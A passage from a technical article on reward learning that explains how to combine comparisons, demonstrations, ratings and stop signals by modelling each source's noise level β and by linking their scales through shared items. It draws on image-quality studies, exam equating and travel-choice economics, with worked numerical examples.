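| True gap | Information from one comparison | Information from one demonstration | One demonstration is worth |
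|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 2.20 | 8.8 comparisons |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.407 | 2.1 comparisons |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 1/41 of a comparison |

The more careful source has more influence when the gap is small, but its choices are almost always correct when the gap is large, so they then provide little information about the gap's size. No single weight on the demonstration loss could reproduce all three rows.

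Because β serves both purposes, changing it for one also affects the other. If a developer trusts the demonstrations and raises their β from 3 to 6 to give them more influence, the plate's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, because the model now explains more of the owner's consistency as care. To change only the influence, the developer can multiply the demonstration loss by a weight and leave β alone.

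The product also relies on the responses being independent. Jeon and colleagues point out that this may fail when people choose what kind of feedback to give. An owner who switches the robot off when they could have corrected its path reveals that no available correction seemed good enough. In a simulated grid with lava, a robot that took the unused option into account narrowed down the reward further and performed better in new grids. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did much worse.

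### Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for

With a response model for each kind of feedback, a program can calculate which request for feedback is likely to be most informative. Jeon and colleagues tested this on eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on three colour values. At each of ten steps, the program requested the demonstration or comparison that it calculated would rule out the most candidate rewards. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

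The program learned most from demonstrations at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. It learned more slowly from comparisons, but they eventually narrowed down the reward further. A program that could ask for either made smaller errors than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. This supports the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons.

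The simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment didn't test the effect of β. The program also scored a comparison by the less helpful of its two possible answers but a demonstration by its average result, which favoured demonstrations.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that noise can change which kind of feedback is more informative. They gave simulated people the same β for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when it was low. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the program can offer two options that help distinguish between the likely rewards.

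### Measuring β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues measured β by giving people a known reward, such as a number of points for each colour of floor, and asking them to give feedback as if that reward were their own. With the reward known, β is the only unknown in the response model. This calibration also solves the problem of units, because it expresses the noise in every kind of feedback in points. It assumes that people are as careful when giving feedback on their own preferences as on an assigned reward.

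In the simulations, a person gave five responses under each of four known rewards, and then five under a reward that the program had to infer. The fitted values of β were off by about 0.05 on average. Rewards inferred with them were about as good as those inferred with the true β, but assuming β = 1 gave much worse rewards when the person's responses were noisier than that value implies.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks C over D by mistake, although D is better by 3. If the developer assumes β = 1, this choice has a probability of 4.7% under the true reward. If the developer assumes β = 5, the probability is about 0.00003%, so one mistake can practically rule out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

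They also offer a proof that the true reward fits a perfect person's choices best whatever β the developer assumes, but the proof leaves out the sum over options. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.8 and 0.6. A perfect person prefers an item with features (1, 0) to one with features (0, 1), but weights of 0.71 and −0.71 make that choice more probable than the true weights do. The simulations therefore support the advice better than the proof does.

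A wrong β was harmful in these tests partly because they fixed the reward's scale by requiring the squares of the four colour values to add up to 1. When the scale is free, the reward can shrink or grow to compensate for the error. When β was too low, the inferred colour values were less accurate, but the resulting behaviour was still about as good.

Real people also make systematic mistakes, which no β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is behaviour as good as the true reward would produce and 1 is random behaviour. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help for demonstrators who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

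In a small study that followed, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β on four rewards and tested it on the fifth. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values may overstate the evidence.

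If a program chooses its own questions, a wrong β can lead it to ask the wrong ones or to overestimate how reliable the answers are. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and assuming 1 for both led the program to ask the wrong questions. In another, the true values were all 1 or less, with demonstrations the highest, and the program used 10 for every feedback type. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, but overestimated their reliability.

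### When β varies from person to person

β can also differ between people who give the same kind of feedback. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study comparisons of language model answers by annotators who differ in expertise and attention. They replace the constant β with a function of the annotator and the context, described by a list of features x:

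β(x) = k(x) + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The developer chooses k and the functions f in advance, and training estimates the weights w together with the reward.

The unit of reward is identifiable only with the known part k. Without it, doubling all the weights and halving all the rewards would leave every choice probability unchanged. The direction of the reward would also be uncertain. The model allows a negative β for annotators who tend to pick the worse answer, so reversing the signs of all the weights and rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged too.

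Suppose k is 1 for everyone, and f₁ is 1 for experts and 0 for other annotators. The other annotators then have β = 1 by definition, so their noise sets the unit of reward, and w₁ measures how much more reliable the experts are. Liu, Lu and Sun state the condition that k must not be zero everywhere, but that isn't sufficient by itself. If the learned part also contained a constant term, it could cancel the 1 and leave the unit undetermined again. Their assumption that the data carry information about every combination of parameters rules this out.

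They fit the model by improving the reward and the weights in turn, and prove that this converges if it starts close enough to the true values. In simulations that followed the model exactly, 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time. But the intervals were wide. With 600 comparisons, their average length was 1.26, while the true values all lay between 0.25 and 0.5.

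Liu, Lu and Sun use these intervals for a cautious version of best-of-n selection, which picks the answer whose reward has the highest lower bound. This choice can depend on where the zero point of a feature is set, which is arbitrary. Suppose the reward is 0.4 times a single feature, the margin of error on the 0.4 is 0.5, and two answers have feature values of 1 and 2. Their lower bounds are −0.1 and −0.2, so the first answer wins. If the developer subtracts 3 from the feature, which changes no comparison probability, the feature values become −2 and −1. The lower bounds are then −1.8 and −0.9, so the second answer wins. Using the uncertainty of the difference between the two answers' rewards would avoid this.

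### Demonstrations as rankings

LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, replaces the sum over everything a demonstrator might have done with a sum over behaviours the developer has recorded. It treats feedback as a partial ordering, in which some pairs of behaviours are ranked and others are not. It models each behaviour as a choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it.

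Suppose the developer has demonstrations of D and C, knows that D is better, and has seen the system produce A and B. With β = 1 and the true rewards, the probability of choosing D from all four answers is 0.930, and the probability of then choosing C from A, B and C is 0.665. The probability of ranking D first and C second is therefore 0.930 × 0.665 = 0.62, with A and B left unranked relative to each other. The method can also use demonstrations of failure by ranking them below the system's own behaviour.

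Brown and colleagues allow a different β for each ordering. A loss of 0.1 guarantees a reward gap of at least 2.25 when β is 1, but only 0.75 when β is 3. The gap also depends on how many of the system's behaviours are in the set. To give a demonstration a probability of 95% against one inferior behaviour, its reward must be 2.9 higher, but against 100 equally inferior ones it must be 7.6 higher. The size of the set therefore affects the scale of the reward, even though that size is unrelated to what the demonstrator wants.

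All the experiments used simulated feedback. Replacing some of the good demonstrations with demonstrations of failure helped in only one of four tasks, a grid with a cliff, where the average true return rose from 580 to 883. In Ant, it fell from 3,000 to 754. The cliff task also needed a special ordering, because the system's own early attempts could be as bad as the demonstrations of failure, so it would have been wrong to rank them higher.

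### The four response models in MAVRL

*MAVRL* (2026) is a more complete attempt at a shared reward, with separate response models for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. It uses the Bradley-Terry model on returns for comparisons, a noisy demonstrator who chooses by long-run value for demonstrations, and an ordered logit with learnable cut-points for ratings.

The stop model is less familiar. At each step, it measures how far the robot's action falls short of the best available one in long-run value. It adds up these shortfalls, discounting earlier ones by a factor ρ per step, and calls the total S. The chance that the person stops the robot at that step, if they haven't already, is

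1 − exp(−λS),

where λ says how strict the person is. Suppose λ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1. After an action that falls short by 2, the chance of a stop is 63%. If the next action is perfect, S falls to 0.2 and the chance to 10%.

A stop means something different in MAVRL than in Jeon and colleagues' model, where it means that standing still would be better than continuing. In their model, a stop is evidence about the return from continuing relative to a fixed alternative, which can serve as a zero. In MAVRL, the person judges how far the robot falls short of the best it could have done. Potential shaping leaves that shortfall unchanged, so the stops can't establish a zero. The type of scale that stops provide therefore depends on the response model.

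A single neural network represents the reward for all four kinds of feedback. For each state and action, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which express the best estimate and its uncertainty. A second network estimates long-run values, which the demonstration and stop models need. Training maximises

(sum over feedback types of the average log-probability of the responses) − λ₁ × (divergence from the prior) + λ₂ × (agreement between rewards and long-run values).

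The prior is a starting assumption that each reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last term keeps the two networks consistent, since an action's long-run value should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

### MAVRL compared with averaging

The MAVRL paper compared joint training with averaging separately trained reward models on three small grids and a spacecraft-landing task. It scaled returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

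| Task | Average of separate reward models | All four kinds trained jointly | Best single kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 | 84.1 (stops) |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 (demonstrations) |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 | 78.3 (comparisons) |
| Spacecraft landing | 59.9 | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) |

In every task, averaging did worse than both joint training and the best single kind of feedback. The researchers attribute this to the separate models' different scales and shaping. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because joint training also lets each kind of feedback correct what the network learns from the others.

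The joint model had more feedback than any single-type model, and its advantage mostly disappeared on the grids when the total amount was equal. On the grid with a cliff, 64 pieces of feedback divided among all four kinds gave a score of 61.9, about the same as comparisons or ratings alone. Dividing them between demonstrations and ratings gave 99.1. On the grid with a trap, comparisons alone gave 74.5, while all four kinds together gave 46.3. A correct joint model can combine whatever feedback exists, but a developer shouldn't necessarily collect every kind.

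### When the response models are wrong

The researchers also generated feedback that was much noisier than the model assumed. The true β was 0.01 for comparisons, where the model assumed 5, and 0.1 for demonstrations, where it assumed 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated person much less likely to press stop than the model assumed. The table shows the joint model's performance as a share of its normal performance.

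| Wrong assumption about | Grid with a cliff | Grid with sparse rewards | Grid with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Demonstrations | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ratings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Stops | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| All four | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The other feedback made up for errors in the comparisons, ratings or stops, but not in the demonstrations. A demonstrator with β = 0.1 takes an action that is worse by 1 about 90% as often as the best action. A model with β = 10 predicts about one such action for every 22,000 best actions, so fitting it to the demonstration makes the bad action look good. Random comparisons do less damage, probably because there were 64 of them and they partly cancel out, whereas the grids had only one demonstration.

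Leaving the demonstrations out would have been better than including them with the wrong β. Comparisons and ratings alone scored 92, 82 and 90 on the three grids, while all four kinds of feedback scored 38, 50 and 73 when the demonstrations' β was wrong. Adding feedback can therefore make a shared reward worse. The errors tested were extreme, with the assumed β too high by a factor of 100 or more. The tests didn't include assumed values that were too low, which Ghosal and colleagues found less harmful.

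### Does a joint likelihood remove the need for weights?

The MAVRL paper argues that its method doesn't require developers to choose a weight for each kind of feedback, because the data and the response models determine the weights. Several of the developer's choices still affect these weights.

The noise parameters are the most important, as the results for demonstrations show, and their values are hard to compare. The simulated comparisons had a β of 5 applied to the average reward per step, which corresponds to a β of 0.5 for the total reward over the 10-step clips used on the grids. The demonstrations had a β of 10 applied to long-run values. The rating formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

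The training objective adds another weight by averaging within each kind of feedback. On the grids, the single demonstration therefore counts as much as all 64 comparisons together, whereas every response would count once in the product of probabilities that the method starts from. This weighting may partly explain why misjudged demonstrations did so much damage.

The prior also favours one unit of reward over others, because it assumes that rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and λ₁ sets how strong this effect is. If the developer halves every β, the same feedback implies rewards twice as large, and the prior pulls them towards zero more strongly. The researchers tuned λ₁ and λ₂ by automatic search, and in the tests with equal amounts of feedback they picked the settings that gave the highest true return. A developer working with real people can't choose settings this way, because the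 true reward is unknown.

Even so, replacing weights with response models is an improvement. A weight of 0.3 on the demonstration loss is hard to check, but a β of 3 implies how often a person will choose the better of two actions, and a calibration test can refute that prediction. The paper also suggests estimating the noise parameters along with the reward instead of fixing them.

The MAVRL experiments used only simulated feedback, generated by response models of the same form as those the method assumes. The main results therefore show how well joint training works when those models are right. With real annotators, the developer would first have to find the ratio between the β values for different kinds of feedback. If the owner gives comparisons only for cups and demonstrations only for plates, the developer can't determine this ratio even from unlimited feedback.

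## Linking the scales through items measured in more than one way

When the robot's owner gives comparisons only for cups and demonstrations only for plates, the feedback fits a plate worth 3 and a demonstrator with β = 1 as well as it fits a plate worth 1 and a demonstrator with β = 3. The developer needs a linking item to decide between them. This is an item that both kinds of feedback measure, such as a plate that the owner also judges in comparisons.

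### What the overlap must contain

The overlap needed depends on how the scales differ. Comparisons and demonstrations differ only in their unit, so one difference in quality measured both ways can link them. Numerical ratings also have their own zero, so linking them to comparisons requires at least two shared items of different quality.

Suppose raters mark four answers, A, B, C and D, from 0 to 100, and the average marks are 30, 40, 50 and 80. Annotators compare only B and C, and choose C 73.1% of the time. With β = 1, C's reward is therefore 1 higher than B's, so if rewards are linear in marks, ten marks equal one unit of reward. Setting A's reward to 0 gives B, C and D rewards of 1, 2 and 5. The marks place A and D on the same scale as B and C, even though annotators never compared them.

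An error in the link affects every converted rating. If annotators had happened to choose C only 70% of the time, ten marks would convert to 0.85, and the estimated gap between A and D would be 4.2 instead of 5. Linking items that are further apart in quality give a more accurate slope, until the comparisons become nearly unanimous or the ratings reach the limits of the rating form. The slope can't be estimated from two items of equal quality, and checking whether the relation is a straight line requires at least three items.

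Comparisons must also connect the linking items, directly or through a chain. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, the distance between the pairs remains unknown.

### Fusing image ratings with comparisons

Researchers who study image quality have worked out this kind of link in detail. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, start from Thurstone's Case V, with qᵢ for the true quality of image i and σ for the noise in people's impressions. They assume that a rating m measures the same quality on a different scale:

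quality = a × m + b.

The slope a converts rating points into units of quality, and the offset b aligns the zeros. A third number, c, allows ratings to be more or less noisy than comparisons. The probability of all the data is then

P(comparisons | q, σ) × P(ratings | q, σ, a, b, c).

They multiply this by a weak prior on the qualities and search for the values of q, a, b and c that maximize the product. They fix one image's quality at 0 and set σ to 1.05, so that a gap of one unit again means a 75% preference. The fit then converts the ratings to this unit.

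They tested the straight-line assumption on one collection of compressed videos and one of distorted images. People rated both on continuous scales, so there were no cut-points to estimate.

| Collection | Correlation between ratings and comparison scores | c | Time per rating | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 compressed videos | 0.98 | 1.5 | 6.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| TID2013 images | 0.90 | 1.24 | 7.7 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

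The times for the videos exclude ten seconds of compulsory viewing. For the images, a straight line fitted well except at the bottom of the scale, where comparisons placed a few images lower than ratings did. One would expect this if raters could not score below the lowest point on the rating scale, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to justify fitting a curve.

Adding the ratings hardly changed the scores in either collection, because the comparisons had already determined them well. Ratings made more difference in a set of judgments of people's ages from photographs. The comparisons in this set fell into unconnected groups, so they couldn't be scaled without the ratings. The ratings connected the groups, and the combined estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true ages, compared with 0.89 for the ratings alone.

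Combining ratings with comparisons can be less accurate than using ratings alone. In a task about spelling mistakes, the typical error was 0.79 for ratings, 0.95 for comparisons and 0.89 for both together.

### What the noise factor measures

In the formula used by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, a rating has a standard deviation of cσ in rating points. Converting points to quality multiplies this by a, so the noise in common units is a·c·σ and the ratio of rating noise to comparison noise is a·c. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead interpret c = 1.5 as meaning that ratings of the videos were 50% noisier than comparisons, which omits the factor a.

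The paper reports c without a, but another analysis of the same videos allows a rough estimate of a. In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues found that one unit of quality corresponded to about seven points on a rating scale from 0 to 100, which makes a about 0.14. If c = 1.5 applied to the raw ratings, people's ratings of a video would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, and ratings would be about five times as precise as comparisons. Hardly any group of people agrees that closely. If ratings were instead 50% noisier than comparisons, the standard deviation would be about 11 points, which is much more plausible. The published values of c therefore probably come from ratings already rescaled so that a was close to 1.

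The paper advises running a small pilot study and choosing ratings if c is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. Changing the form from 0–100 to 0–10 divides c by ten and multiplies a by ten, leaving the product a·c unchanged. The choice of method could therefore change merely because the form is numbered differently.

The printed formula for the ratings has a second problem. It gives the probability density of the converted rating, a × m + b, when it should give the density of the recorded rating, m. The formula therefore lacks a factor of a, and shrinking a makes the ratings look more probable just by squeezing the converted values together. This biases the fitted slope downward. Suppose the comparisons have already fixed the qualities of the linking items, and individual ratings vary as much because of noise as because of quality. The fitted slope would then be half the true one, and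 the estimated qualities of new items with only ratings would be half as far apart as they should be. Multiplying the density by a for each rating removes the bias.

### Comparisons between different images

Most studies of image quality ask people to compare only versions of the same picture or video, so each original and its versions form a separate group, like the groups in the age data. Researchers can give the groups a common zero by assigning every undistorted original a quality of 0. But the score of a badly distorted version still depends on a chain of comparisons leading back to the original, and errors build up along it.

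Zerman and colleagues measured the effect on the 60 videos, which were versions of five originals. When they compared only versions of the same original, one unit of quality corresponded to 5.6 rating points for one original and 9.4 for another. After they added comparisons between versions of different originals, the range narrowed to 6.5 to 8.4 points. The variance of these ratios fell from 2.80 to 0.64, and the overall correlation with the ratings rose from 0.925 to 0.979. The earlier figures already included a similar number of extra comparisons between versions of the same original, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

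In ten sets of images, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found no evidence that people's judgments are noisier when they compare two different scenes. The study had only ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) later linked four datasets from different laboratories, each with its own a, b and c. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* lists four types of comparison that the overlap needs: between versions of one picture, with the undistorted original, between different pictures, and between datasets. They collected 6,000 new comparisons, whereas TID2013 alone used at least 500,000. On held-back comparisons between datasets, the differences in the linked scores had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with people's choices.

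They also tried to do without linking data by training a neural network to compute one shared quality score, followed by a separate straight-line conversion to each dataset's own ratings. For pairs from different datasets, the shared score had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices. Reward models with a shared network and separate outputs for ratings and comparisons may have the same problem, because sharing a network doesn't by itself put two scales in the same unit. A network that starts from a large language model may generalise better than this one, but a developer would need some linking items to find out.

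### A free constant for every prompt

Reward models for language have the same separate groups, because annotators normally compare answers to a single prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the freedom this leaves as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and C can be any function of the prompt. Both rewards fit the comparisons equally well.

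The constants cause trouble when developers combine several reward models by taking the lowest or the median score. Suppose one model scores two answers 0 and 1, while another scores them 11 and 10. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the combined ranking matches the first model's. Adding 20 to both of the first model's scores would fit the comparison data equally well, but the lowest scores would then be 11 and 10, and the combined ranking would match the second model's. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards 0. All the models then follow the same convention, but the zero still isn't measured. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two useless answers to another would both average about 0.

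Ratings can measure the constants. For the answers to one prompt, let e be the difference between an answer's reward and its rating, and ē the average of these differences. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē².

The (e − ē)² term depends only on distances within the prompt. The ē² term is lowest when the average reward for the prompt equals its average rating, so it fixes the prompt's constant.

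Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used this split to test whether the constants matter. They trained three versions of a reward model on four rated answers to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned the correct average for each prompt, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third had no term for the average. They then used each model to select its top-scoring 30% of answers from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts.

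With a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the version without averages, and 0.11 points higher than the version with shuffled averages. But the version without averages was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%. A developer who used a benchmark like RewardBench to choose between them would have picked the worse model for filtering data.

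However, the constants in a model trained only on comparisons do contain some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six released reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The selected answers became worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the largest loss was for a model trained on comparisons. Evidently that model had learned something useful about prompts while being trained to rank answers, although the comparison loss didn't require it.

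Such information is an unreliable basis for a fixed threshold. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset kept 46% to 60% in a related dataset. Some of that increase may be due to better answers, but a developer can't tell how much without ratings of both sets.

Another way to fix the constants is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the model's mathematics allows this. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about how quality varies, annotators will on average label these comparisons correctly more often than comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Suppose β is 1 and the rewards of answers to a single prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators then choose the better of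 two answers to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, they choose the better of two answers to different prompts 72.5% of the time, because the gaps in reward tend to be larger.

The proof assumes that annotators are as careful when comparing dissimilar answers as similar ones, and that it makes sense to ask whether a good poem is better than a correct date. A higher share of correct labels also doesn't guarantee more accurate distances, since people's choices reveal little about the size of a very large gap. But linking needs only enough of these comparisons to connect the prompts, and the developer can choose prompts that are reasonably similar.

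### Converting ratings into comparisons

A developer can also avoid the straight line by using only the order of the ratings. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues, 2026) did this for light fields, which are images that record a scene from many viewpoints. Fifty observers rated 144 processed versions of eight scenes as the same as the original, slightly worse, worse or much worse. They then compared pairs of versions to which they had given the same rating, either "slightly worse" or "worse".

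The researchers turned each observer's ratings into votes. In every pair from the same scene, the version with the higher rating got one vote, or each got half a vote if the ratings tied. If the observer had also compared a tied pair directly, the researchers used that choice instead. They then fitted Case V to each scene's votes separately, with the original fixed at 0.

This method has no a, b or c and doesn't require the steps between categories to be equal, but it discards the size of the differences. An observer who rates one version "slightly worse" and another "much worse" casts the same vote as one who rates them "slightly worse" and "worse". The votes are also far from independent, since 19 ratings by one observer become 171 votes in six of the scenes. The model can't show whether ratings or direct comparisons are more reliable, because it uses one noise level for everything.

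Mahmoudpour and colleagues checked the result by predicting the direct comparisons of observers whose data they had left out. The average logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice was −1.06 with the combined scores and −1.12 with scores from ratings alone, so adding comparisons improved the predictions. But a model that gave every choice a probability of 50% would have done better, at −0.69. Although the method improved the order of the versions, both sets of scores put the compared pairs too far apart. This is probably because observers compared only versions they had been unable to separate by rating, and these pairs are harder to judge than a typical pair.

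### Exams with common questions

Exam boards face the linking problem every year. If the average mark falls, the paper may have been harder or the students weaker. A standard solution, called test equating, is to include some of the same questions in both years' papers. Since these questions are equally hard in both years, a difference in how well students answer them reflects a difference between the students.

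Exam boards that use a statistical model of question difficulty can estimate the link in the same way as a and b. Suppose two common questions have difficulties of −1 and 1 on last year's scale, and 0 and 3 on this year's. A question's difficulty on this year's scale is then 1.5 × its difficulty on last year's + 1.5, and the board can use this formula to convert all the other questions. Real exams need many common questions, spread over the syllabus and levels of difficulty, because any one question may have leaked or appeared in a popular textbook.

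The common element can also be the people taking the test. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, had 18 language models answer both benchmark questions, which have correct answers, and open-ended prompts, for which a reward model scored the answers. They give each language model a single ability θ and each question a difficulty d and a sharpness s. The chance of success is p = σ(s(θ − d)), where σ is the logistic function. For an open-ended prompt, the chance that model i's answer beats model j's is

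σ(γ(pᵢ − pⱼ)).

The number γ, which training estimates, converts differences in the chance of success into the unit of the preferences.

In coding, two rankings based only on the open-ended prompts, each using a different reward model, had a correlation of 0.42. When Li and colleagues added the benchmark results to both, the correlation rose to 0.96. Much of that agreement comes from using the same benchmark results in both rankings. The higher correlation shows that the benchmarks stabilise the scale, but not that benchmark questions and open-ended prompts test the same ability.

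### Stated and actual choices in economics

The closest precedent for combining comparisons with demonstrations comes from research on travel. Economists can observe how people commute, or ask them in a survey which of several imaginary trips they would choose. Actual choices have real consequences, but slow routes are often cheap and fast ones expensive, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and money. In a survey, economists can vary the two independently and include a railway that doesn't exist yet, but people's answers may differ in consistency from their actual choices.

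Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to pool survey responses with actual choices around 1990. Their method assumes that both sources reflect the same preferences and uses a relative scale factor to allow for different amounts of noise. In the terms used here, the factor is β for the survey divided by β for actual choices.

Suppose that in actual choices an extra minute lowers the log-odds of choosing a trip by 0.06 and an extra dollar lowers them by 0.30, while in the survey the figures are 0.03 and 0.15. The survey figures are half as large, so the relative scale factor is 0.5. In both sources a minute is worth 20 cents. If a guaranteed seat on the planned railway raises the log-odds by 0.4 in the survey, that equals 0.8 on the scale of actual choices. The researcher can make this conversion only because time and cost appear in both sources.

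Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in 1993 how to test whether a single factor is enough. They compared a pooled model, in which all the effects differ between sources by the same factor, with separate models for each source. If the separate models fit much better, noise alone can't explain the difference between the sources.

### A linking design for cups and plates

A developer can use the same approach to repair the reward x₁ + 3x₂, which treats a plate as worth three cups. The developer adds two small sets of linking data to the owner's existing feedback.

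| Feedback | How often the owner chooses the first option | What it implies if β for comparisons is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing comparisons: one more cup or not | 73.1% | cup = 1 |
| Existing demonstrations: put a plate away or leave it | 95.3% | β × plate = 3 |
| New comparisons: one plate or one cup | 50% | plate = cup |
| New demonstrations: put a cup away or leave it | 95.3% | β × cup = 3 |

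Here β alone means the value for demonstrations. The new comparisons show that a plate is worth 1, so β must be 3 and the reward becomes x₁ + x₂. A few comparisons are enough to expose the original error. If a plate were worth three cups, the owner would choose it over a cup about 44 times in 50 (88%), instead of about 25. Estimating the difference between a plate and a cup accurately takes more comparisons, and 200 would give a standard error of 0.14.

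The comparisons have already determined what a plate is worth, so the old demonstrations with plates now serve mainly to measure β. The developer can then use β to work out the rewards of other objects from demonstrations, without asking for comparisons that involve them. If the owner puts a bowl away in 81.8% of demonstrations, the log-odds are 1.5, and dividing by β, which is 3 here, gives the bowl a reward of 0.5.

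The new demonstrations with cups test this conversion's assumption that one β applies to every object. If it holds, cups should give the same β as plates. If the owner put a cup away only 80% of the time, the log-odds would be 1.39, and β would be 1.39 for cups but 3 for plates, so no single conversion could fit both. The owner might be more careless with cups, or might want something different when tidying than when judging clips, but the developer couldn't tell which from these four percentages.

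## When ratings, comparisons and demonstrations do not measure the same quantity

Every conversion of units and zeros assumes that the sources measure the same quantity on different scales. If the robot's owner wants something different when tidying than when judging clips, that assumption is false, and finding the right β doesn't help.

Suppose that people who compare two answers judge them by c + p, where c is how complete an answer is and p is how polished it is, while people who rate single answers notice missing content less and judge by 0.25c + p. Answer X has c = 4 and p = 1, and answer Y has c = 2 and p = 2. X wins the comparison by 5 to 4, but Y gets the higher rating, 2.5 against 2. A straight-line conversion with a positive slope keeps the ratings in the same order, so it cannot make them agree with the comparison.

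Linking items might not expose the problem. If every linking item is exactly as complete as it is polished, the comparisons follow 2c and the ratings follow 1.25c. A straight line then fits the linking items perfectly, so the developer has no warning that it will fail for X.

### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree. Thirteen online workers rated 1,000 answers from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments of each answer and each pair, and worked out which answer in each pair had the higher rating.

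| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same verdict in 40.6% of pairs and different verdicts in 59.4%. In 27.5% of pairs, the ratings were equal but the comparison had a winner, and in 17.5% the comparison was a tie but the ratings differed. Ties therefore account for about three quarters of the disagreement, and broad rating categories would produce many ties even if both formats measured the same quantity. The two formats favoured different answers in 14.2% of pairs. These reversals are harder to dismiss, and they made up 34% of the pairs in which both formats had a winner.

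Some of this disagreement is between people rather than formats, since different workers used the two formats. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and the score was 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so agreement across formats was no lower than agreement between workers using the same format. The formats may still differ, because two verdicts that each combine three workers should agree somewhat better than a combined verdict and a single worker's. But the 59.4% disagreement rate doesn't establish a difference. Unrelated verdicts with the same share of ties would score 56%, so even within one format the workers agreed only slightly more than chance.

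HelpSteer2-Preference seems to be a counterexample, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. When annotators strongly preferred one answer, the helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases. But each annotator saw both answers together, rated them, and then chose between them. Someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Wang and colleagues also dropped pairs where even the three most similar preference labels were far apart. Discarding outliers in this way raised the agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

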